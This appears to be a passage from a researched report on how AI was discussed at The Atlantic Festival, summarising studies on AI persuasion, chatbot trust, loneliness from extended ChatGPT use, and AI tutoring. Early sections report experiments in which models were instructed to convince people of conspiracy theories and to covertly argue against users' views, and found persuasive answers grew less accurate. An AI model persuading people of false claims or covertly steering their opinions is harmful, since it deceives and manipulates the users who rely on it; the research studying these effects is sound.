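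Later research has made the concern look at least as important as the benefit. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) reversed the earlier experiment. About 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The model was about as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it. A further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote a theory. So the benefit Thompson described depends on a model's instructions, including whether they require it to be truthful.

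Accuracy and persuasiveness can also conflict. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues have since reported, in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than survey answers because people can more easily say they have changed their minds than give money.

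*Eight Weeks of Stealth AI Persuasion Has Little Effect on Political Views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

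Murati had worried about chatbots that people can't stop using, which would have many chances to influence their users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's result suggests that many small nudges do little, at least on one policy over two months. An open argument is easier to notice but works much better. The experiments with conspiracy theories show that it can also persuade people of a false belief.

### Responsible AI, medicine and robotics

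The Atlantic's August agenda email, *Just Announced* (2024), named Google's Tulsee Doshi as a speaker, probably for the session "The Future of Equitable AI".

On 19 September, the biotechnology company Genentech also presented a session on fairness, which AARP listed as "Bias to Breakthroughs: Transforming Inclusive Clinical Research With AI". Clinical trials often enrol too few people from some ethnic groups, so doctors know less about how well a drug works for those patients. AI can help researchers find suitable patients they would otherwise miss, but a model trained on records of past trials may lead them to miss the same people again. Like Microsoft, Genentech had a commercial interest in its subject, because it runs clinical trials.

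MIT Media Lab's notice of the panel with Pattie Maes and Rodney Brooks lists its subject as the importance of understanding how the use of AI affects people. The notice is undated, but it fits the 2024 programme because The Atlantic's August email lists two other speakers from the same summit, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the economic historian Dror Poleg.

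## What has been said about AI since the festival moved to New York?

The best-documented AI session since the move is "The Future of AI and Humanity", held in 2025. Hanna Rosin, a senior editor at The Atlantic, interviewed Pat Pataranutaporn, a professor at the MIT Media Lab who studies how people behave with AI. They discussed how to design AI to "enhance human flourishing", according to a short summary from the MIT Media Lab. The summary leaves out their arguments, and no recording or transcript appears to be public.

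Stylus (2025), a company that tracks consumer trends, reported that speakers on the festival's AI panels discussed how human ingenuity shapes both what an algorithm produces and how people receive it, and urged developers to put human creativity and thinking first. Stylus named no speakers, but it mentioned research suggesting that a person's view of an AI system affects how they use it and what they get back. Pataranutaporn had published that finding two years earlier, so the passage is probably based at least partly on his session.

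### One chatbot, three descriptions

The finding comes from an experiment by Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. They asked 310 people to talk for about half an hour to a chatbot meant to support mental health, and to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it would try to manipulate them, and a third that it had no motives.

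Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. The other half talked to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules and often turns a person's statement into a question. Each chatbot followed the same instructions whatever the researchers had said about it.

Most people accepted a favourable or neutral description of the chatbot. Afterwards, 88% of those told it was caring and 79% of those told it had no motives believed what they had been told, compared with only 44% of those warned that it was manipulative. Ruby Liu, who led the study with Pataranutaporn, suggested to MIT News that the warning had made people form their own opinion instead of adopting the one they heard.

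People who believed the chatbot was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and better at its job. The effect was stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, probably because a language model responds much more to the user's tone. People who expected kindness wrote more warmly, and GPT-3 answered more warmly, which seemed to confirm their expectation. Pataranutaporn told MIT News that describing an AI to users "does not just change their mental model, it also changes their behavior".

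The researchers chose the descriptions at random, so differences between the three groups are good evidence that a description can change how people see a chatbot. The comparison between people who believed the chatbot had a caring motive and people who did not is weaker evidence, because researchers can't assign beliefs. Someone who already liked AI may have been more likely both to think the chatbot was caring and to rate it highly. The researchers did ask about such attitudes in a questionnaire, printed in the paper's supplement, which had people rate statements such as "AI can help people feel happier" from 1 to 7.

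The experiment also measured people's opinions of the chatbot's advice, not whether the advice helped them. A person may trust a chatbot more without becoming healthier. According to MIT News, the researchers cautioned that companies could use similar statements to deceive people about what an AI system can do or what it is for. Developers who want people to be better off therefore have to consider how they describe a product as well as how it works. The weak response to the experiment's warning also suggests that a label urging caution would not protect every user.

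### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Pataranutaporn also worked on a much longer experiment by the Media Lab and OpenAI. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The participants and the chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages. Questionnaires measured how lonely people were, how much they socialised with others, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot and how problematic their use of it was.

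The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups, combining three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. One version used text, one a neutral voice and one a more expressive voice. Some participants could talk about anything, while others received daily prompts on either personal or impersonal subjects.

| Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| People with personal prompts ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent | Random assignment |
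| Voice seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavier users | Random assignment to voice or text, but people chose how much to use it |
| People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent, had more problematic use and socialised less | Correlation |
| People who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it | Correlation |
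| Participants were on average slightly less lonely after four weeks, and socialised slightly less | Change over time, with no comparison group |

All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it makes people more or less lonely than not using it. The average change over the four weeks could have happened anyway, perhaps because of the time of year.

The result about heavy use most resembles Murati's warning about addictive design, but it has at least two explanations. Long conversations with a chatbot may take the place of time with friends, or lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer because they have fewer friends to talk to. The researchers took account of how lonely people were at the start, but this only partly solves the problem, because a participant could have split up with a partner in the second week, become lonelier and then turned to ChatGPT more often.

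Design features such as a daily limit or a reminder to stop could help if heavy use causes loneliness. But if loneliness causes heavy use, a limit could deprive someone of company without replacing it. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning people to different amounts of use, including none.

De Freitas and colleagues came closer to such a test in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). They found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. But their longest study lasted a week, too short to show whether people who feel better after each conversation with a chatbot might still have fewer friends after a year.

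Participants in the four-week trial used ChatGPT for a little over five minutes a day on average, close to the minimum, so few of them can have been heavy users by ordinary standards. In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An average across all users could easily miss serious harm to that small group.

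### Classrooms and other subjects in 2025

Outgoing's listing for the 2025 conversations on childhood mentioned both AI in classrooms and "modern parenting in the digital age", which suggests that the speakers treated AI as part of a wider discussion about children and technology.

Research on teaching is also relevant to Pataranutaporn's subject, because it compares different designs of the same technology. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving away the answer, and a third had only their books and notes.

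The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutoring version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than students who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. The tutor's hints prevented most of the harm but produced no lasting gain. Better work with AI is therefore poor evidence that a student has learned more, and a school that wants to measure learning has to test students without it.

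Pataranutaporn had worked on a similar idea with adults. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically sound. Some received an AI system's explanation of what was wrong with a statement, and others received the same information as a question. People spotted more of the flawed statements when the system asked a question, even though its explanations were always correct. A question leaves the reader to do the last step of the reasoning. This takes more effort, so a company whose system asked questions might lose users to a competitor that gave the answer.

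AI came up in two other parts of the 2025 programme, according to Stylus. Speakers on health presented drug discovery with AI as a route to better cancer treatments. Panels on transport discussed self-driving and electric vehicles, how to persuade Americans to change their habits, and obstacles such as safety. Stylus also reported, as a separate subject from AI, on apps that offer an alternative answer to loneliness by helping people meet in person.

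The guests that year included Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, and the investor Mark Cuban. Both were due to appear in the opening session, according to Downtown Alliance, but its notice does not list their topics.

### The 2026 festival

Little is on record about AI at the 2026 festival. The early programme, as summarised in thenote.app's *The Atlantic Announces First Speakers and Programming*, included conversations about the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, the future of American cities and the difficulties of higher education, as well as live recordings of The Atlantic's podcasts. The summary doesn't mention AI, though it could have come up in several of these sessions, most obviously the one on higher education.

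None of the speakers in the advance notices came from a company known mainly for developing AI models, and none was an official in charge of AI policy. Whitney Wolfe Herd, the founder of the dating app Bumble, was probably the closest to the subject. In 2024 she had suggested that people's AI assistants might one day date each other to find good matches for their owners. Chip Roy, a Republican House member, could vote on AI laws, and Pete Buttigieg, who had left office since his 2024 appearance, was returning.

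WorldPing's *Zoe Kazan’s ‘East of Eden’ Series, Colin Kaepernick, Padma Lakshmi*, a summary of a Hollywood Reporter story, reports that the later line-up added the writer Malcolm Gladwell and the actor Ben McKenzie. McKenzie is known as a critic of the cryptocurrency industry rather than of AI.
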